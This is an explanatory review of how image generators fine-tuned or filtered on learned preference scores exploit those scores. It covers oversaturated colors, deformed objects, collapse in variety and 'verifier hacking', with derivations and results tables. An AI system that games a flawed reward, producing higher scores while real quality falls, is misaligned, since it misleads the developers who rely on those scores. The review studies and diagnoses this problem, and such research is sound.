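Annotators for HPSv3 weighed aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, but recorded only which image they preferred. The model has to work out from many such choices which features matter. Suppose that among pairs that are otherwise equal, the more vivid image wins 60 percent of the time. The training loss is then lowest when vividness adds

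$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

points to an image's score. This is a fair summary of the choices, but the comparisons probably include few images with unnaturally strong colors, so they don't show the model where more color stops helping.

The bias could also arise even if no one prefers vivid color. Newer generators usually follow prompts better than older ones. If the newer generators' images also have stronger contrast and busier backgrounds, a preference model may learn to reward contrast and clutter because they appear in the better images.

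HPSv3's data could add another bias. Ma and colleagues kept the 10 percent of photographs in each category that the aesthetic predictor scored highest, and took about 332,000 images from Midjourney, a generator popular with artists. But the real photographs could also teach the model what natural colors look like. Ma and colleagues don't report testing either effect.

*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) says that generators easily exploit HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, because of biases in its training data. This is plausible, but showing it would require training the same preference model on data with and without the suspected bias. The evidence that strong color itself raises the scores is better. Ma and colleagues got oversaturated images when they used PickScore only to choose among images over several rounds, without training a generator on it.

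### Good images that lose points

Preference models can also give detailed images lower scores. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo made from short prompts with images it made from more detailed versions of those prompts, written by a language model.

| Score | Images from short prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
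|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

Ba and colleagues explain the drop with an approximate formula for CLIP's similarity score:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\cdot I(v)}}$$

Here $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and $I(v;t)$ is the amount they share. Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared with the prompt, scores $8/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.63$. A richer image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores only $9/\sqrt{360} \approx 0.47$, although it covers more of the prompt. Preference models built on CLIP or BLIP could inherit this penalty on image detail that the prompt doesn't mention. The formula is only a rough analogy, since CLIP doesn't measure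 information this way.

The measured penalty is small for the preference models. By the Bradley-Terry formula, ImageReward's drop of 0.041 would lower an image's chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 49 percent, and the changes in HPSv2 and PickScore are tiny. Ba and colleagues also seem to have treated images from expanded prompts as better based on how they were made rather than on human votes. But someone who asks for "a dog" may not want the misty hillside that a language model added.

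This penalty also doesn't predict what a generator learns from the score. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator with DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient, using one preference model at a time. The version trained on PickScore added detail, even though PickScore had slightly penalized detailed images. It also distorted colors and styles, and its score for colors on GenEval fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Training on HPSv2 mainly changed the tone of the images and left the overall GenEval score at 0.69. Training on ImageReward changed the images very little.

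### How GRPO trains an image generator

Many recent experiments use GRPO instead of a reward's gradient. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025) adapted GRPO to flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. A flow matching model learns the direction from a noisy image toward a clean one, and the sampler follows that direction step by step.

Normally, this sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. GRPO needs random variation at each step, because it works by making some random choices more probable than others. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise during sampling and correct the direction so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. The noise level is

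$$\sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, and $a$ sets the overall strength. With $a = 0.7$, the level is 2.1 at $t = 0.9$ and 0.23 at $t = 0.1$, so the sampler explores most while the broad layout is still forming. Training then works much as in DDPO, by making the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more probable.

The main difference is that GRPO compares each image only with a group made for the same prompt in the same round. An image's advantage measures how far it is above or below the group's average. For an image $x_i$ with reward $R(x_i, c)$ for prompt $c$, the advantage is

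$$A_i = \frac{R(x_i, c) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Liu and colleagues save time by using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 afterward.

Using a human-preference model as the reward is very effective at raising that model's scores. "DanceGRPO" reports that average HPS rose from 0.239 to 0.365. Adding the CLIP score to the reward lowered HPS but made the images look more natural, so at least part of the HPS gain had come with a loss of naturalness.

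### How normalization inflates small gaps

Suppose four images for one prompt have HPSv2 scores of 0.2800, 0.2801, 0.2802 and 0.2803. The mean is 0.28015 and the standard deviation is about 0.00011, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.28, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.58 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are a thousand times larger. The update therefore gives a difference that probably means nothing the same weight as a large difference in quality.

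Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in GRPO. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group, their derivation gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_r}$$

so the gradient grows as the scores move closer together. Their setup encourages such clustering, because all eight images in a group start from the same noise and are likely to look alike.

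When Flow-GRPO was used to train the generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, the reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160 as the colors became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a preference model built on a vision-language model, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and led to hacking sooner, which is consistent with the diagnosis that tightly clustered scores contribute to hacking. However, the comparison covers only two reward models, and they differ in many other ways.

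The table shows held-out scores for the generator before and after training on HPSv2.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 |

The first three benchmarks check whether an image contains what the prompt asks for. UniGenBench, developed by Wang and colleagues, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each requirement. In a check of 400 judgments, Gemini's matched those of the majority of five people 83 percent of the time. GenEval scores fell most for counting objects, from 71.6 to 62.8, and for giving each object the right color, from 42.3 to 34.8.

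Anyone using only the last three scores as held-out metrics would have concluded that the training worked. PickScore is a weak check on HPSv2 because both are built on CLIP and trained on human choices between generated images.

Normalization can explain only part of the hacking. If the tiny reward gaps were pure noise, they would favor different features for different prompts, and most of their effect would cancel out over many updates. They do lasting damage when they consistently favor the same thing, such as a slightly more saturated image. Normalization then amplifies a bias that the preference model already has. Dividing by each group's reward spread distorts training by giving groups of nearly identical images as much weight as groups with clear winners. If every group had the same spread, the division would have the same effect as a higher learning rate.

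Another experiment in the same paper suggests a different cause. Wang and colleagues replaced each image's UnifiedReward score with the share of other images in the group that it beat, and the dark style became much weaker. But using shares doesn't remove the inflation. In the four-image example, the shares would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalize to the same advantages as before. Shares may help by limiting the influence of outliers. If the top image scored 0.3000 instead of 0.2803, its advantage would rise from 1.34 to 1.73 under the ordinary formula but stay at 1.34 with shares.

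*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that the highest score a good image can reach differs from prompt to prompt, and argues that training toward one fixed target for all prompts causes hacking. In the loss it criticizes, the target is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, but the underlying concern applies to GRPO too. Once all the images for a prompt are about as good as the generator can make them, the remaining score differences are mostly errors. Normalization scales those differences back up, so the updates for that prompt never taper off.

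### Training on one reward at a time

The single-reward experiments by Hong and colleagues also covered rewards that measure how well an image matches its prompt. The researchers trained separate copies of Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that can both interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps each. One copy used HPSv2 as its reward, another used the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third used an alignment model, which is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

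| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Appearance of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor | Object detector, alignment model | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colors |
| Object detector | Object detector | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the requested objects |
| Alignment model | Alignment model | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the requested objects |

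PickScore and the held-out metrics VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently under any reward. When HPSv2 was the reward, scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains but still produced oversaturated images.

Each generator drifted toward what its reward could measure. A detector finds a requested object more easily when it is large, centered and on a plain background, but beautiful light or a convincing setting doesn't raise the reward. HPSv2 responds to overall appeal, so a bright sunset can make up for a missing object.

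Structural defects remained with every reward. Besides the bent rackets and duplicated limbs, Hong and colleagues found objects blended together, such as a human body with a bear's head. They saw similar trends with a larger generator, Janus-Pro-7B.

### Can the rewards recognize a deformed image?

Hong and colleagues scored their 202 pairs of clean and deformed images with each reward to find out why the defects persisted, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

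| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Alignment model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score within about 7 points of 50 percent, so HPSv2's result is no better than chance and the aesthetic predictor's is slightly worse. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.280 and the deformed one 0.299.

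The detector and the alignment model gave both images the same score in more than 70 percent of the pairs, so during training they would usually not reward repairing a defect. When their scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. HPSv2 never tied, which is worse for GRPO because every pair produces an advantage, and almost half of those advantages favor the defective image.

ImageReward did noticeably better than HPSv2 on such defects, but it still gave the deformed image the higher score in 31 percent of the pairs.

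### Are more accurate preference models harder to game?

"Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment" argues that reward models that track human judgment closely are harder to game because they leave fewer shortcuts. It classifies CLIP and HPS as weak rewards, with accuracies of 60 and 73 percent on human preference data, and two models by Ba and colleagues as strong, with accuracies of about 88 percent. The two strong models are ICT, which measures how fully an image covers the prompt, and HP, which scores an image without using the prompt.

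Most of that difference in accuracy comes from the images made with expanded prompts, which the dataset always ranks first. On human-judged pairs of ordinary images, Ba and colleagues report accuracies of 65 percent for both ICT and HP, 67 percent for HPSv2 and 75 percent for PickScore. PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection, but ICT and HP are still strong mainly at recognizing images made with expanded prompts.

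The training results only partly support the argument. When Ba and colleagues fine-tuned their generator on CLIP, the least accurate reward, the generator collapsed and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. None of the preference models caused such a collapse under the same method. But PickScore, the most accurate of them, lowered the GenEval score the most, to 0.66.

### Real gains alongside the damage

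The Janus-Pro generators trained on HPSv2 were worse than the originals in some respects but not all. Hong and colleagues tested them on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge. For example, a prompt asking for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o judges each image, and the overall score is weighted 70 percent on consistency with the prompt, 20 percent on realism and 10 percent on aesthetics.

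| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| Janus-Pro-1B trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Janus-Pro-7B trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

The small generator improved on every measure, including realism, despite its oversaturated colors and deformed objects. Reward hacking and real gains can therefore occur in the same training run. The large generator improved only in aesthetics and did worse overall. On a second benchmark, with two fine-tuned models as judges, the small generator again improved and the large one again did worse.

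The most likely explanation is that the small generator had more room to improve. When its images are poor, most changes that raise the HPSv2 score also make them better. The large generator starts closer to the point where the easiest way to raise the score is to exploit HPSv2's errors. Even the small generator didn't improve on every measure. Hong and colleagues found slightly lower faithfulness after HPSv2 training at both sizes on EvalAlign, a benchmark that checks whether images are true to reality.

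Liu and colleagues report a better result with PickScore. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and their automatic measures of image quality didn't fall with or without a KL penalty, though the images lost variety without one. They describe this as very little reward hacking. But the measures included DeQA and the aesthetic predictor, neither of which reliably detected deformed images in Hong and colleagues' test.

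Few studies have asked people to compare a tuned generator with its original. Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts, judging both visual appeal and how well each image expressed the prompt. The generator trained on HP won 70.9 percent of its comparisons with the original, the one trained on ICT won 56.2 percent, and the one trained on the product of the two scores won 67.3 percent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a learned preference score can produce images that people like better. But the researchers designed these rewards themselves, and HP had learned from images made with expanded prompts, so the result may not apply to PickScore or HPSv2.

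Annotators never compared the version trained on PickScore directly with the original, so the study doesn't show whether it was better. The indirect evidence conflicts. The HP version won less often against the PickScore version (61.7 percent) than against the original, which suggests that training on PickScore helped. But the version trained on the product of ICT and HP won more often against the PickScore version (71.4 percent) than against the original, which suggests that it hurt.

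More recently, "Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment" reported a win rate of nearly 80 percent in human evaluations. Its method combines several rewards and removes any that start to cause visible damage, so the result is weak evidence about training on a single preference model without such protection.

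## Why do optimized generators lose diversity?

Generators fine-tuned on a score tend to make increasingly similar images, and a more accurate score wouldn't fully prevent this. Each image is scored separately, so a generator can maximize its average score by repeating its highest-scoring image. Errors in the score and weaknesses of the training method reduce diversity further.

### A perfect score still gives nothing for variety

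Suppose a reward agrees exactly with human judgment, and the best picture of a wolf that a generator can make scores 7.0. A hundred copies of that picture have a higher average score than a hundred different wolf pictures scoring between 6.6 and 7.0, so training favors the copies.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a generator can produce any distribution of images, the one with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best image for each prompt. Jena and colleagues argue that this collapse would happen with any reward, whereas Clark and colleagues had described reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. Randomly disabling parts of the reward model, a technique called dropout, doesn't prevent the collapse, because the result is another reward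 with its own best image.

The proof assumes that one image scores higher than all others. If several tie for the highest score, any mixture of them gets the same reward, so an even mixture gets no more than copies of a single image.

A perfect reward would still depend on the prompt. A generator trained on it might draw the same watercolor every time someone asked for one, but it wouldn't draw a watercolor for someone who asked for a photograph.

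### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the generator for moving away from its original distribution. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of image $x$ for some prompt, and $p(x)$ is its probability after fine-tuning, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $p$, define a new distribution that multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward:

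$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p_0$ and leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $p^*$. Researchers call this an exponentially tilted version of the original.

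Suppose a generator draws four styles equally often, with rewards of 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 7.0. The table shows each style's share at the optimum.

| $\beta$ | Style scoring 6.0 | Style scoring 6.2 | Style scoring 6.4 | Style scoring 7.0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 23% | 42% | 6.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93% | 6.95 |
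| 0.05 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% | 7.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the reward by only 0.05 points but removes almost all the remaining variety. A developer who watches only the average reward would see a small improvement.

The tilt depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can constrain the model tightly under one reward and loosely under another. HPSv2 scores often differ by only a few hundredths. At $\beta = 0.2$, a lead of 0.02 multiplies an image's probability relative to its rival's by only about 1.1. GRPO complicates this because its normalization inflates small score gaps. As the images become more alike, this has roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

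The penalty also doesn't make rare styles more common. If two styles have the same reward and the original generator produces one nine times as often as the other, the ratio stays nine to one at every $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) identifies both low penalties and equal rewards as common settings in which the optimum tends to concentrate on too few good answers.

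### Loss from errors in the reward

Now suppose that people rate all four styles 6.4, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.6. At $\beta = 0.2$, that style's share rises from 25 to 87 percent. The generator loses most of its variety, and the images are no better on average. If people really did rate that style 0.6 higher, the same shift would have improved average quality.

Reward errors can also make images for different prompts more alike, which a perfect reward would discourage. For example, if a reward is biased toward glossy pictures, a glossy picture will score well even when the prompt asks for a minimalist drawing.

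### Loss from incomplete optimization

The formula for $p^*$ describes the end of a perfect optimization, but real training can lose more variety than the optimum requires. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, point to the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\left(r(x) - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)\right]$$

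The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the current generator and its probability under the original model. The average covers only images that the current generator makes. If the generator makes fewer and fewer ink sketches, the logarithm becomes negative for each remaining sketch, and the penalty pushes their probability back up. Once the generator stops making sketches, no samples remain to trigger that correction.

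Dropping a style also lowers the objective surprisingly little. *TMPO* (2026) notes that an image with zero probability contributes nothing to this form of KL divergence, however common it should have been. The objective still falls slightly because the probabilities of the other images have to rise. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, a generator that drew only the best style would fall short of the optimal objective by $-0.2\log 0.93 \approx 0.014$ points, so training could easily stop there.

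A generator may also be unable to represent $p^*$. For text generators whose answers are either valid or invalid, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ in this case favors whichever achievable distribution produces valid answers most often, even if that distribution has collapsed.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes collapse, whatever algorithm optimizes it, though their experiments cover language and chemistry models. Image experiments suggest that the algorithm matters too. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares two policy-gradient methods used to optimize the aesthetic predictor's score. For all four animals tested, the standard method, PPO, produced the least varied images, while the other, LOOP, reached a higher reward with more variety.

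Kang and colleagues found a larger difference between SEIKO and SQDF. The Bootstrap versions of the two methods reached almost the same aesthetic score, but the average distance between images was 0.24 for SEIKO and 0.53 for SQDF. Methods that reach similar rewards can therefore lose different amounts of diversity.

### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of images:

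$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The distance $d$ often comes from LPIPS, which compares a network's features at matching positions in two images, or from DreamSim, whose features are tuned to human judgments of similarity. The average pairwise distance $D$ doesn't show how many different kinds of image there are. If 100 images form two groups of 50 identical pictures, and the groups are 0.8 apart, $D$ is about 0.40. It is also 0.40 for 100 different images that are each 0.40 from every other.

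Recall needs a reference set, and for fine-tuned generators Jena and colleagues use images from the original generator. They draw a sphere around each new image that reaches its tenth-nearest neighbor. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere, so a generator that switched from photographs to equally varied watercolors could get a very low recall. To avoid this, they also propose a spectral distance that compares only how widely the two sets spread in each direction of feature space. Because this distance ignores where the images lie, it can't distinguish useful variety from an equally wide spread of bad pictures.

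Noise and artifacts can raise these scores. Adding different random specks to 100 copies of a picture would increase the distances between them. A badly deformed image may lie far from all the others, so its sphere is huge and can take in many reference images, which increases recall. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that precision and recall weren't robust to such outliers, and proposed replacements called density and coverage. *Position* (2025) tested fidelity and diversity metrics on a set of sanity checks, and every metric failed many of them.

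Measures of diversity can also move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues tested CADS, a sampling method meant to increase variety, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average DreamSim distance between images rose from 0.75 to 0.78, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.66, meaning the images no longer covered everything the original generator made. The PickScore reward also fell.

People can judge variety directly. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) showed participants two grids of four images and asked which had "higher variety". This avoids the errors of feature networks, but four images reveal little about rare styles, and judgments of variety don't show which grid people prefer.

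### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of variety in generators trained on preference models. They call this preference mode collapse and define it as a form of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs, such as images in a single style or with constant overexposure. They attribute it to biases in the reward model and propose a way to correct the reward.

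In one example, a generator prompted for minimalism made an oily, overworked picture. A person scored it low, but HPSv2.1 scored it high. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores of glossy images, which suggests that the reward model could detect the gloss to some extent but normally gave it too little weight.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, contains 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions:

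- **Identity:** Prompts request portraits of people with different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between faces, so lower is better.
- **Style:** Prompts request 27 styles of art. The program finds the closest real artwork to each generated image and estimates how much of the collection the generator could cover, relative to a set of real artworks.
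- **Layout:** Prompts request two to five objects of one kind. A detector locates the objects, and the score is higher when their positions overlap less between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** Prompts request particular levels of brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of those three properties across the images.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with existing fine-tuning methods. SRPO is a direct method, while the other two use GRPO.

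| Generator | Identity similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety. Style coverage fell by 75 percent, tone variety by 59 percent and layout variety by 31 percent, while faces became 40 percent more similar. DanceGRPO showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. SRPO improved on the original model in every dimension except tone, but it didn't raise the HPSv2.1 score. It trained for only 20 steps, its recommended length, while the other two trained for 300. Its result therefore doesn't show that a direct method can raise this reward without a collapse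 in variety.

Most of these losses probably come from reward errors rather than from the lack of a reward for variety. The style and tone prompts specify different looks, so a generator that produces the same look for all of them isn't following them. The GenEval score also fell, from 0.663 to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and 0.517 with Flow-GRPO. The loss of layout diversity is the exception, because the layout score compares images generated from the same prompt.

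The scores don't measure whether the variety is appropriate. Random overexposure would increase tone variety even if no image had the requested brightness. If one image shows three boats and another shows five, the two unmatched boats raise the layout score, so counting mistakes can register as variety. The face-recognition network could also rate a deformed face as unlike all the others.

A vote by 20 people supports the main result. For each of 80 sets of prompts, they chose which of five generators best delivered the requested variety without repetition. An even split would have given each generator 20 percent. On tone, the original FLUX got 26.7 percent of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. On style, the original got 18.2 percent and Flow-GRPO 8.6 percent. However, Flow-GRPO's settings came from a run that used PickScore, and settings tuned for HPSv2.1 might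 have reduced diversity less.

### An independent measurement

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss with different generators and measures. The table shows their results for GRPO without a KL penalty and with PickScore as the reward. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. Rewards are rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Generator | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
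|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.27 |
| After GRPO | 0.38 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| After GRPO | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |

Recall measures overlap with the original generator's images, so it exaggerates the loss of diversity if the generator has also moved to a new style. The DreamSim distance and the Vendi score don't use a reference set, and each fell by 42 to 53 percent. Training on HPSv2 had similar effects. Artifacts usually inflate diversity, so they are unlikely to explain a drop this large. *GARDO* also reports poor diversity for GRPO without a KL penalty.

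Both teams were promoting their own remedies, so they had a reason to show existing methods at their worst. But their measurements share almost nothing except the general training approach, so the result is unlikely to depend on one benchmark.

### Do users want a narrower range?

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because an untuned generator makes many bad images and eliminating them narrows its range. Someone who needs only one picture of a wolf may never notice that everyone else gets the same one. Liu and colleagues say that their method for preserving diversity is mainly for tasks with several valid outputs.

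The reply is weaker when users have different tastes. A preference model learns from pooled choices, so the style with the highest average score won't be everyone's favorite. In the four-style example, suppose a user wants the style that scores 6.4 and asks for four images. The original generator has a 68 percent chance of producing that style at least once. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.2$, the chance falls to 17 percent.

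It also can't justify generators ignoring a request. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who voted on tone saw prompts that asked for particular lighting, and they chose the original FLUX more than twice as often as either GRPO version.

People who compare single images, as in the votes that favored Ba and colleagues' tuned generators, never see the repetition, so their votes can't settle the matter. In a more relevant study by Jena and colleagues, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing ordinary DRaFT generators with a version that used the original generator for the early denoising steps and gradually switched to the tuned one. They rated the mixed version higher for diversity and image quality, and no lower for how well the images matched their prompts. DRaFT had therefore removed more than bad images. However, mixing in the original generator could also have reduced artifacts,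 so the higher quality ratings don't show that people value variety for its own sake.

A better test would let people request images for their own purposes, show them one set from the original generator and one from the tuned generator, and record which set contained the image they chose to use.

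## Is selecting by score safer than training on it?

Choosing among a few finished images by score is usually safer than training on that score, because every candidate is still an ordinary output of the generator. This protection weakens as the number of candidates grows, and it mostly disappears when a program uses the score's gradient to adjust the generator's starting noise. Developers also use scores to choose settings, checkpoints and training images, and those choices affect every image the generator makes afterward.

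### How far best-of-N can move the output

In best-of-N selection, the generator makes $N$ images for a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, but the distribution of images that users see changes. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's images that a given image outscores. The image is kept if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ candidates. Selection therefore multiplies the image's original probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 4$, an image with the median score becomes half as likely, and the highest-scoring image becomes four times as likely.

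Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the selected images gives the KL divergence from the original distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N \,\|\, \text{original}) \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Researchers had often quoted the right-hand side as the exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, a generator that can make just two images, each half the time, never moves further than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $N$ gets. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the candidates, as with images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

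Suppose a score overrates some flaw so much that any image with the flaw outscores every image without it. The table shows how often the selected image has the flaw, depending on how common the flaw was before selection.

| $N$ | Bound on KL | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 images | Flaw in 1 of 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

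Selecting the best of $N$ candidates can't make any image more than $N$ times as likely, so a small $N$ protects well against rare errors. Even 1,000 candidates are unlikely to include one of the faint patterns that inflate CLIP scores. But many generators already make some glossy or oversaturated pictures, and if a score overrates those, 64 candidates are enough to find one.

### Searching with different scorers

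In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treated sampling as a search for good starting noise. They applied their simplest method, best-of-N, to FLUX.1-dev with 200 varied prompts and enough computation for 96 candidates per prompt. The table shows the winners' results for each score used to select them. It also includes grades from 0 to 100 by the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the selection.

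| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other score, but only by 2 or 3 percent. Ma and colleagues contrast this with the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw in fine-tuning. They argue that because search does not change the model, the selected images stay within the distribution it learned.

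Staying within that distribution doesn't guarantee natural-looking pictures, though. HPSv3's developers got oversaturated images when they selected with PickScore. Gemini's grades also can't replace human judgment. With 64 rounds of search by average rank, its grade for originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4 and its grade for following the prompt rose from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and internal consistency stayed at 97.0. Both started near the top of the scale, but they give little sign that selection removed defects.

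The choice of scorer mattered more on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images have the requested colors, shapes and arrangements. Selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. The benchmark grades texture with a version of BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on, so shared errors may account for some of that gain. But selecting by ImageReward also gave the best scores on counting and spatial relations, which the benchmark grades with a separate object detector.

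Diversity fell when Ma and colleagues selected from more candidates. On ImageNet, they chose the images that a DINO or CLIP classifier matched most strongly to the requested class. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID eventually got worse. Precision rose and recall fell, which suggests that individual images improved while the set covered less of the real data. They call this "verifier hacking", where the verifier is the model that scores the candidates.

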